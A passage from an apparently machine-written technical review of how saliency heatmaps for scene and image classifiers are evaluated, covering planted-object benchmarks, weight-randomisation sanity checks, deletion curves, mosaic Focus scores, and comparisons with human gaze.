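‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R.

The first term keeps the class scores f nearly constant, the second stops the patch from disappearing, and R keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the chosen region. People can still recognise the result as a dog. The method passes if adding the patch raises the average value in the region from 0.40 to 0.42, a 5% change, but fails if the average rises to 0.60, a 50% change.

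### Which methods highlighted the dog

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, closely followed by Grad-CAM. TCAV makes no heatmap, so Yang and Kim compared its scores for "dog" in the two networks. Guided backpropagation gave the dog similar values even when the dog's importance changed. The plain gradient also had low contrast, but SmoothGrad improved it.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the input dependence rate, meaning they produced the fewest false positives. They were also the exceptions on the third score, where most of the other methods gave the harmless dog much more importance than the original pixels in over 80% of the examples. In one picture, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM all clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim point out that methods that multiply their result by the image, such as integrated gradients, are likely to respond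 to anything visible.

The third score may count some accurate heatmaps as failures, because the optimisation allows positive and negative contributions to cancel. Suppose the dog's ears raise the score for "bamboo forest" by 2 and its body lowers it by 2. The output stays the same, but the network has responded to both parts, and a faithful heatmap of positive contributions would mark the ears. The second score is also unreliable when the dog covers a patch of blank sky that the network ignored too. Both averages should then be about zero, so noise determines which is lower. Random regions gave a rate of around 50%, so only results well above that are informative.

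The model contrast score avoids both problems because it compares two networks on the same picture. Yang and Kim also tested it with dogs in only some of the scene classes. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dogs lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. As more classes contained dogs, the dogs became less useful to the network. The TCAV and Grad-CAM scores followed this decline closely, while the other methods' scores changed much less.

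### Pasted objects and real scenes

Yang and Kim's benchmark pastes objects into scenes, such as a dog with sharp edges in the middle of a bamboo forest. These objects look little like the furniture in an ordinary room. Yang and Kim accept that a method which does well on their images may still fail on real ones, but they argue that a method which fails this simpler test will probably fail harder ones too. This argument is reasonable for methods that ignore the network. But the pasted outline may mislead a method that responds to edges, and natural objects often blend into their surroundings more smoothly.

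A bigger difference is that the objects in real scenes are informative. Training on BAM teaches a network to ignore objects, whereas networks trained on Places develop units that respond to beds and lamps because these help identify rooms. The version with dogs only in bamboo forests is closer to real scenes. Even there, the network recognised 78% of the forests without the dog, much as a network might recognise a bedroom without its bed.

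BAM also tests only whether a heatmap leaves out a region that didn't matter, not whether it shows the parts of the forest that did. A heatmap for the scene network could highlight one bamboo stalk, omit the texture that filled the rest of the frame and still score well because it didn't highlight the dog. BAM therefore wouldn't detect that rescaling had removed evenly spread evidence.

### Randomising the network

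Another way to create a test with a known answer is to erase what the network has learned. If a heatmap stays the same afterwards, it can't have been explaining what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers, working backwards from the last layer to the first. At each stage, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals.

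The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, so these methods passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. In a photo of a library, where the shelves and books have many edges, such a map could easily look like a convincing explanation.

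Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But when the signs were kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The shape came mainly from the image, and only the signs, which many heatmap displays discard, depended on the network.

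Grad-CAM's result also depends somewhat on the similarity measure. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did to theirs. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, so two of them may have similar patterns even when they highlight different things.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about the classes. The explanations from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from integrated gradients still showed the shapes of handwritten digits, and someone looking only at the picture could have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

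*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much one can conclude from the first test. It treats the question as one of cause and effect, and tries to remove confounding factors, meaning anything other than the weights that could make two heatmaps alike. On tasks designed for this purpose, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. This result weakens the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network, but it doesn't make the method's unchanged maps on Inception-v3 any more useful.

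Randomisation suits scene labels because it needs no outline, although the Inception-v3 experiments used object labels. Klotz and colleagues applied a version of it to scene networks, measuring how much more disordered a heatmap became when all the weights were random. Grad-CAM did clearly better than random heatmaps on all three of their datasets, while LIME did no better than random on any of them.

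Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network. A map that always left out the walls of a bedroom would still change with the weights and pass, even if the network relied on the walls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Agarwal and Nguyen used deletion scores to compare heatmaps on Places365. A deletion score is the area under a curve that plots the label's probability against the share of pixels removed, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important. An insertion curve plots the probability as pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image in the same order. A good heatmap should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly.

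The same redundancy that hampers removal methods makes these curves hard to read for scenes. Klotz and colleagues show the problem with an aerial photograph that is mostly agricultural land. They ranked its pixels with Grad-CAM and removed them in both directions. These are the network's probabilities for "agricultural land":

| Pixels removed | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
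| 10% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The two directions give almost the same result after the first 10%, but they differ by 0.35 at 50%, so the heatmap did rank the pixels better than chance. Comparing both curves avoids attributing to the heatmap a slow fall that any ranking would produce.

The filling can also distort the curve. In another photograph from the same dataset, blacking out a rectangle of farmland raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The probability was still 0.38 when most of the image was black. These values may reflect how the network handles black areas more than they reflect the farmland.

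In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) apply deletion and insertion to labels that name places. They trained a ResNet50 on 100,000 street photographs to decide whether a picture came from France, India or Japan, and it was right for 87.4% of test images. No particular object defines a country, just as none defines "Tokyo" or "Pittsburgh", although people who play geolocation games often look for road markings, signs and types of vegetation.

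The researchers made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and three other methods, and used a separate network to divide the photographs into object-like pieces. They scored each piece by how much of it overlapped with the most highlighted pixels, its average importance, and the importance at its centre. They then turned the high-scoring pieces into rectangular crops. In the deletion test, they covered all the crops and measured the fall in accuracy, while in the insertion test they covered everything except the crops. They repeated both tests with random crops of similar size and total area, ten times per image.

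On 600 photographs, the crops chosen with heatmaps did better than random crops in both tests, with every combination of methods. The comparison with random crops is essential because covering any large part of a photograph will lower accuracy, and keeping a large part will usually preserve some accuracy. This is good evidence that the heatmaps located useful regions.

It is weaker evidence that the network relied on objects such as cars or signs. The procedure turns every highlighted area into object-like pieces, so it can't show whether the network used the signs or the colour of the road around them. Rectangular crops also include some background. The comparison of segmentation methods has another problem, which Durrieu and colleagues partly recognise. One method did poorly at deletion, probably because it produced few pieces and therefore covered less of the image. A fair comparison would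 give every method the same area. Durrieu and colleagues also covered all the crops at once, which gives one point on each curve and doesn't show whether the crops were ranked correctly.

### Grids of whole photographs

Placing several photographs in a grid gives even a desert something to be distinguished from. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, built two-by-two mosaics from two photographs of a target class and two photographs of other classes. They then made a heatmap for the target class and computed

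Focus = (positive importance in the two target photographs) / (positive importance in the whole mosaic).

If a heatmap for "desert" assigns total importance of 40 and 35 to the two desert photographs and 15 and 10 to the other two, its Focus is 75/100 = 0.75. Random importance gives 0.5. Focus doesn't depend on where in a photograph the importance falls, so a heatmap can cover an entire desert without lowering its score. The photographs also remain intact, which avoids most of the unnatural patches that deletion creates.

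Grids have been used mainly with object labels, but Arias-Duart and colleagues also tried them on scenes. They took networks pretrained on Places365, fine-tuned them on MIT Indoor 67, and made 100 mosaics per class. The table compares their average Focus with that of ImageNet networks. It includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed.

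| Network | Labels | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | scenes | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet | objects | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | scenes | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| VGG16 | objects | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | scenes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18 | objects | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM did about as well on scenes as on objects, while SmoothGrad stayed close to chance on both. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scene networks had only 67 classes to separate and were more accurate than the object networks. Even so, LRP with VGG16 did noticeably worse on scenes than on objects. One possible reason is that a mosaic puts four rooms into a grid that held only one when VGG16's fully connected layers were trained, which may disrupt scene recognition more than object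 recognition.

A Focus score depends on both the network and the heatmap method. In one mosaic of classrooms and kindergartens, the Grad-CAM map for "classroom" had a Focus of 0.85. In another, the score was 0.60, because one classroom photograph showed no tables and gave the network little evidence. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in the network. The heatmap may be accurate even though it leaves that classroom blank. A heatmap that explains why a mosaic looks like a library may also be accurate if it highlights shelves in a bookstore.

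Randomising the weights tested whether Focus depends on the network. For a VGG16 that distinguished dogs from cats, Grad-CAM's average Focus score fell from 0.94 to 0.49. For an Inception-v3, randomising only the last layer lowered the average to 0.5. Scores were also somewhat higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, partly because importance spilled over the borders between photographs.

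*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus to negative importance, which could show whether a method identifies evidence against a label. The extension applies only to methods that produce negative values.

None of these scores guarantees that the network did not use the other photographs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) solves this with DiFull, a test that changes the network so that each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. A photograph in the bottom right corner then cannot influence the class score for the top left, so any importance that an explanation of that score assigns to it is an error.

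Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in these two corners. Only one could have affected the score, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients across positions. If a unit has a gradient of 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.25, and Grad-CAM applies that weight wherever the unit is active. Methods based directly on gradients made almost no errors of this kind, since the gradient in a disconnected photograph is zero.

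The ranking was different on ordinary grids. Integrated gradients did poorly at the pixel level, but came close to Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer. So part of Grad-CAM's good performance in the Focus table may come from explaining only the last step of the network, where the feature maps already separate the photographs well. The trends across layers were similar in seven networks, including GoogLeNet.

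These experiments used photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR10, which have object labels, and included only those that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. That requirement would exclude many ordinary scenes because their labels overlap too much for the network to be that confident. DiFull needs no object outlines and could be used with a network trained on scenes. Like Focus, though, it can give a perfect score to a heatmap that marks the beds in a bedroom but omits the walls.

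### Testing the tests on aerial scenes

Different scores often favour different methods. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found that the scores seem to measure different properties of a heatmap, and that results on one dataset may not hold for another. Klotz, Burgert and Demir therefore tested ten scores on scenes, using five attribution methods (Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME, occlusion with a sliding patch, and DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a baseline) and three datasets of aerial photographs.

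One test of a metric's reliability disturbs the image or the network. A small disturbance that leaves the predicted label unchanged should hardly affect the metric's scores, while a large one that changes the label should clearly affect them. The test combines the results into a number from 0 to 1.

| Kind of metric | What it rewards | Reliability of the two metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | heatmaps that stay stable under slight noise | 0.79 and 0.68 |
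| Randomisation | heatmaps that depend on the weights or the class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Complexity | heatmaps that concentrate on few pixels | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | a fall in the prediction when important pixels disappear | 0.60 and 0.56 |
| Localisation | importance inside the outline of the class | 0.52 and 0.51 |

Localisation came last because a class often filled the whole image. A metric that always returns 1 is stable under small disturbances, as it should be, but it also does not change under large ones. It would score 1 on half of the criteria and 0 on the other half, averaging 0.5, which is almost exactly what the two localisation metrics scored.

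The complexity metrics are based on the assumption that a good explanation is compact. For a photograph of a forest, occlusion marked nearly all the trees and scored 0.08 for sparseness. LRP highlighted a small area and scored 0.47, although Klotz and colleagues consider its map misleading. Such a metric would favour heatmaps that hide diffuse evidence.

Redundancy and the artificial filling weakened the faithfulness metrics. One metric correlates the importance of removed pixels with the fall in the prediction, so there is almost nothing to correlate when the prediction barely changes. For a metric that removes whole segments, changing the order of removal improved reliability more than changing the fill colour. Reliability rose from 0.61 to 0.64 when average colour replaced black, and to 0.75 when the least important segments were removed first.

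Klotz and colleagues recommend robustness and randomisation metrics, and Grad-CAM as a general baseline. Grad-CAM had the highest average over all the metrics, 0.65, compared with 0.46 for random heatmaps. But on one of the robustness metrics, random heatmaps beat all five methods on two of the three datasets, because random noise looks much the same from one run to the next. Random heatmaps also came first on one of the randomisation metrics. Klotz and colleagues caution that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, and these results are a good reason not to choose an explanation method by its average score.

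Unlike the photographs in Places, aerial scenes are viewed from above, without a horizon or a clear foreground, and their labels name types of land, such as forest or farmland. Images in the three datasets have an average of 1.7 to 2.9 labels, and each label may cover only part of the image. Localisation should be a bigger problem in Places, where a single label always covers the whole photograph. The complexity metrics may cause fewer problems there, at least for bedrooms and offices, because a few objects can provide much of the evidence. The aerial results are probably a better guide for deserts and cornfields.

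## Comparing heatmaps with where people look

Researchers can also check a heatmap by comparing it with human attention, which they record with an eye tracker or by asking people to mark regions by hand. This is appealing for scenes because it provides a target region even when there is no object to outline. But it works only if people agree on which part of a scene, such as a desert, matters, and a heatmap that matches human attention may still misrepresent what the network used.

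### Three ways of recording human attention

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, showed 25 people 60 photographs from Places365, ten from each of six categories. Lighthouses and windmills depend on a single object, so they stand in for object labels here, even though Places365 counts them as scenes. Offices and dining rooms depend on several objects and their arrangement, and both contain tables and chairs. Deserts and wheat fields depend mainly on global properties such as openness.

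Participants pressed one of six keys to categorise each photograph. They went through the whole set three times, with a different task each time:

- Spontaneous gaze: they only had to categorise the photograph while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. This doesn't require people to know what they rely on, but salient objects and the centre of the picture attract the eye even when they are irrelevant.
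- Gaze-pointing: they also had to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision.
- Drawing: after pressing the key, they outlined the most relevant area with a mouse. This avoids stray glances, but people may not know which areas they actually used.

All participants did the tasks in the same order. Earlier viewing therefore could not affect their spontaneous gaze, but they had already seen every photograph twice when they drew their outlines.

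The network was a ResNet-152 trained on all 365 categories of Places365, with a top-5 accuracy of 85%. Müller and colleagues made its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, always for the correct label, even if the network ranked another label higher.

### Measuring the similarity

To make a gaze map, the researchers added up the fixations of all participants and gave longer ones more weight. For drawings, they counted how many outlines contained each pixel. They then kept the highest 5% of each map, did the same with the Grad-CAM heatmap, and computed the Dice score of the two regions A and B:

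Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Both regions cover 5% of the image, so the score is the share of one region that lies inside the other. Two regions placed at random would score 0.05 on average. The second measure was the correlation between the full maps, which is 1 if their values rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
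|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Dice, gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Dice, drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Correlation, spontaneous gaze | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Correlation, gaze-pointing | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correlation, drawing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the Dice score was 0.43 for objects, 0.26 for indoor scenes and 0.11 for landscapes, the order Müller and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted that the task would make no difference for landscapes, and the differences there were not significant.

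Their other predictions were less accurate. They expected the task to matter little for objects, but drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM much more than either kind of gaze did. For example, people sometimes looked at boats near a lighthouse, but the drawings and Grad-CAM usually left the boats out. For indoor scenes, they expected gaze-pointing to be the most similar to Grad-CAM, but it was no more similar than drawing. Spontaneous gaze was the least similar.

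In office scenes, participants always looked at any people, while Grad-CAM highlighted a face only once. Participants also included the people in their drawings, so they apparently considered a person at a desk to be evidence for "office" rather than a distraction.

Of the two indoor categories, dining rooms gave results like those for objects, because attention concentrated on the table, while offices gave results like those for landscapes. Whether a scene has a single dominant object seems to matter more for the overlap than whether it is indoors.

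### Why deserts score so low

For landscapes, drawings had the lowest Dice score in the table, 0.06, which is hardly better than chance. Yet their correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.55, as high as for objects. Müller and colleagues explain that the Dice score compares only the areas that received the most attention, while the correlation compares how attention was distributed over the whole image.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the Dice score can be for evidence that fills the frame. Suppose sand covers 60% of a photograph, and both the participants and the network rely on all of it equally. Small irregularities then decide which 5% of each map comes out on top, so each region is in effect a random piece of the sand. The expected Dice score is

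0.05 / 0.60 = 0.083,

although the agreement is perfect. Two maps with nothing in common would score about 0.05, so the measure can barely distinguish the two cases. The observed scores of 0.06 to 0.13 are therefore poor evidence that the network used different parts of the landscapes from people. Grad-CAM's tendency to lose diffuse evidence may lower the scores further.

The drawings fit this account. Some participants outlined all the sand in a desert, while others marked a small, arbitrary patch. Together, the outlines covered 60.5% of the average landscape, compared with 14.3% of the average object photograph. If most people outline all the sand, the top 5% depends on where the few small patches happen to overlap.

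The human maps also agreed less with one another for scenes. The average Dice score between the three tasks was 0.61 for objects, 0.44 for indoor scenes and 0.30 for landscapes. For landscapes, drawings and spontaneous gaze scored only 0.17, although they came from the same people looking at the same photographs. Grad-CAM scored 0.13 against spontaneous gaze, which is only slightly lower.

Drawings may have correlated better with Grad-CAM than gaze maps did only because they covered more of the image. Drawings and Grad-CAM both gave some weight to most of a scene, while the gaze maps left over 60% of each image blank. Müller and colleagues reject this explanation because drawings and gaze correlated more strongly for scenes than for objects, even though the areas they covered differed more for scenes. Their argument shows that coverage isn't the only factor, but it may still contribute.

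### Recognising a scene from 5% of the image

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) tested which maps are better guides to the scene, since a low similarity score doesn't show this. The researchers blacked out everything in each photograph except the top 5% of a map and tested whether people could still recognise the category. They used the same 60 photographs and the maps from gaze-pointing, drawing and Grad-CAM, and added XRAI, which divides the image into regions along its edges and ranks the regions by their integrated gradients.

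In the first experiment, 24 people saw a category name for one second, followed by a segment, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. Non-matching names could come from any of the other five categories, so participants could often answer by exclusion. For example, a dark square might be hard to identify as a computer monitor, but it clearly isn't part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new people, prevented this by always pairing a non-matching segment with the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. In the third, 32 participants from the first two rated how well each segment depicted its category, from 1 to 10.

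The table shows response times and error rates from the second experiment and ratings from the third. Guessing would give 50% errors.

| Images | Measure | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Response time | 900 ms | 828 ms | 1,059 ms | 947 ms |
| | Errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| | Rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Response time | 1,026 ms | 995 ms | 976 ms | 1,292 ms |
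| | Errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| | Rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Response time | 1,014 ms | 947 ms | 1,002 ms | 1,088 ms |
| | Errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| | Rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

XRAI worked better than Grad-CAM for objects but worse for scenes. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. In dining rooms, however, it tended to mark the dishes on the table, and people recognised its indoor segments as easily as those chosen by other people. XRAI tended to mark uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and windows, which could belong to many rooms.

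The first experiment gave much the same pattern, except that Grad-CAM and XRAI did not differ significantly for objects. For indoor scenes, participants' error rate was 12.5% with XRAI and 5.4% with Grad-CAM. Müller, Thoß and colleagues note that the original evaluation of XRAI used only ImageNet, which may have hidden its problems with scenes. Their own objects were both tall buildings, though, so Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are all equally distinctive.

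### Showing the same segments to the network

The researchers then gave the segments to the ResNet-152 that Grad-CAM and XRAI were meant to explain. Each cell in the table shows how many of the 20 segments had the correct label among the network's top five predictions.

| Images | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Indoor scenes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
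| Landscapes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Müller, Thoß and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the results from people and the network largely agreed about the two explanation methods. Grad-CAM and XRAI differed by only four photographs for objects and three for landscapes, and the network recognised no indoor scenes.

When the researchers enlarged the segments, the network recognised more scenes but fewer objects. For indoor scenes, it did consistently better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM. With XRAI segments covering more than 30% of the image, its top-5 accuracy reached about 90%. People, who saw only the 5% segments, had found the XRAI segments of the same rooms the hardest to recognise. The difference in segment size means the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the regions most useful to a network aren't necessarily the clearest explanation for a person.

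The network also recognised more objects from people's drawings than from its own heatmaps, possibly because Grad-CAM missed important evidence. The shape of the visible area might also have helped, since a careful outline of a lighthouse is shaped like a lighthouse. Gaze segments were scattered blobs, which people could interpret but which may have confused a network trained on whole photographs. The black surroundings could have affected all four kinds of segment, as they can in any removal test.

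### What agreement with people can validate

*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that agreement with human gaze should take precedence over other criteria, because explanations are ultimately for people. But gaze contains no information about the network. As in comparisons with an object's outline, an accurate heatmap scores badly if the network relied on something people didn't look at, such as the ceiling lights of an office. Even a fixed blob in the middle of every picture would get some credit, because people tend to look at the centre.

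*GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that combine vision and language, reports a case of such a mismatch. A model answered a question correctly using the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. Both were good evidence for the answer. The paper concludes that an explanation that agrees with people isn't necessarily faithful, and that the model's evidence can still be valid when people look elsewhere.

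Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out that a mismatch between a heatmap and where people look has at least three possible causes: the network may use unsuitable areas, the heatmap may misrepresent the network, or people may be wrong about what matters. A similarity score can't distinguish between these causes. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a person and a network can use different properties of the same place. Both may rely on a lighthouse, for example, but the person may use its shape and the network its texture.

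The problem could be worse for scenes if networks and people use different evidence. *How Is Scene Recognition in a Convolutional Network Related to that in the Human Brain?* (2016) found that a pretrained network relied heavily on objects and fine features, and less on large-scale layout. People also look mostly at objects, so their gaze could match such a network's heatmaps even if they recognised the scene by its layout.

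Gaze may not show what people used to recognise a scene. They can recognise its general category at a glance, without moving their eyes. Participants in the 2023 experiment took about two seconds to respond, and some of their eye movements may have accompanied the search for the right key. The analysis also left out the fixation already under way when the photograph appeared, which is when participants may have recognised the scene. Using only the next fixation hardly changed the overlap with Grad-CAM (0.26 instead of 0.24 for spontaneous gaze), so at least the later eye movements did not distort the result much.

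The task also matters, because participants chose among six categories while the network had to separate 365. Seeing a person at a desk is enough to rule out deserts and lighthouses, but not a home office or a computer lab. Müller and colleagues expect that people would have looked at more distinctive areas if the categories had been more similar. They also doubt that any map of attention could show a difference in the relations between objects.

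Comparing a heatmap with human gaze is more informative when independent tests, such as those where the important areas are already known, have shown that the heatmap is faithful, because the comparison can then show whether the network uses the same areas as people. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) examine whether three kinds of network do so, using chest X-rays and photographs of birds and faces. They treat eye-tracking data as the ground truth but never train the networks on it. For one kind of network, the heatmaps covered almost the same areas as human gaze, but the correlation between the two was close to zero. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion for object photographs as well as for deserts.

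### Human studies as a measure of usefulness

There is a good case for involving people, because a faithful heatmap is of little use if nobody understands it, and an explanation that makes no sense to users can make them distrust an accurate network. But a useful explanation has to help with some task, and that task is seldom recognising the scene, because people can usually see for themselves that a photograph shows a dining room. Müller, Thoß and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether heatmaps are useful, because they included no comparison without explanations. They also cite two earlier studies in which heatmaps did not improve people's classification of fully visible images.

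A better test is whether explanations help people predict what the network will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such experiments with 1,150 participants. Some studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and some without. A third group received maps of visually striking areas, which contained no information about the classifier, and became worse at predicting its decisions. That a plausible but uninformative heatmap can mislead people is a strong argument against judging heatmaps by their resemblance to gaze. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar procedure, in which participants study explained examples and then predict the network's answers for new images without explanations.

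No user studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to test explanations of scene classifiers. Participants in *ProDG* (2026) judged explanations for ImageNet and bird photographs. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people looked at heatmaps and masked ImageNet photographs and answered the question "What is this object?" They then chose the best heatmaps, with instructions to avoid any too broad to be informative. For a desert scene, those instructions would count against a heatmap that correctly marked all the sand.

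Stefani and colleagues describe a study in which Kang and colleagues compared CAM heatmaps with human attention when people judged how safe a street looked. This may be the closest recent work on whole scenes, since a safety judgement, like a scene label, covers the whole picture. Kang and colleagues measured how similar the heatmaps were to human attention, not whether the heatmaps helped anyone.

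The right test also depends on what a user wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and finds that existing measures mostly neglect the second. That question is often more useful for scenes with similar contents. Researchers could test an explanation of why a network chose "library" over "bookstore" by asking participants to predict which label it will give to new photographs of shelves. Any improvement in their predictions may be small, since the concept lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested helped participants predict a network's output barely more than example images did.
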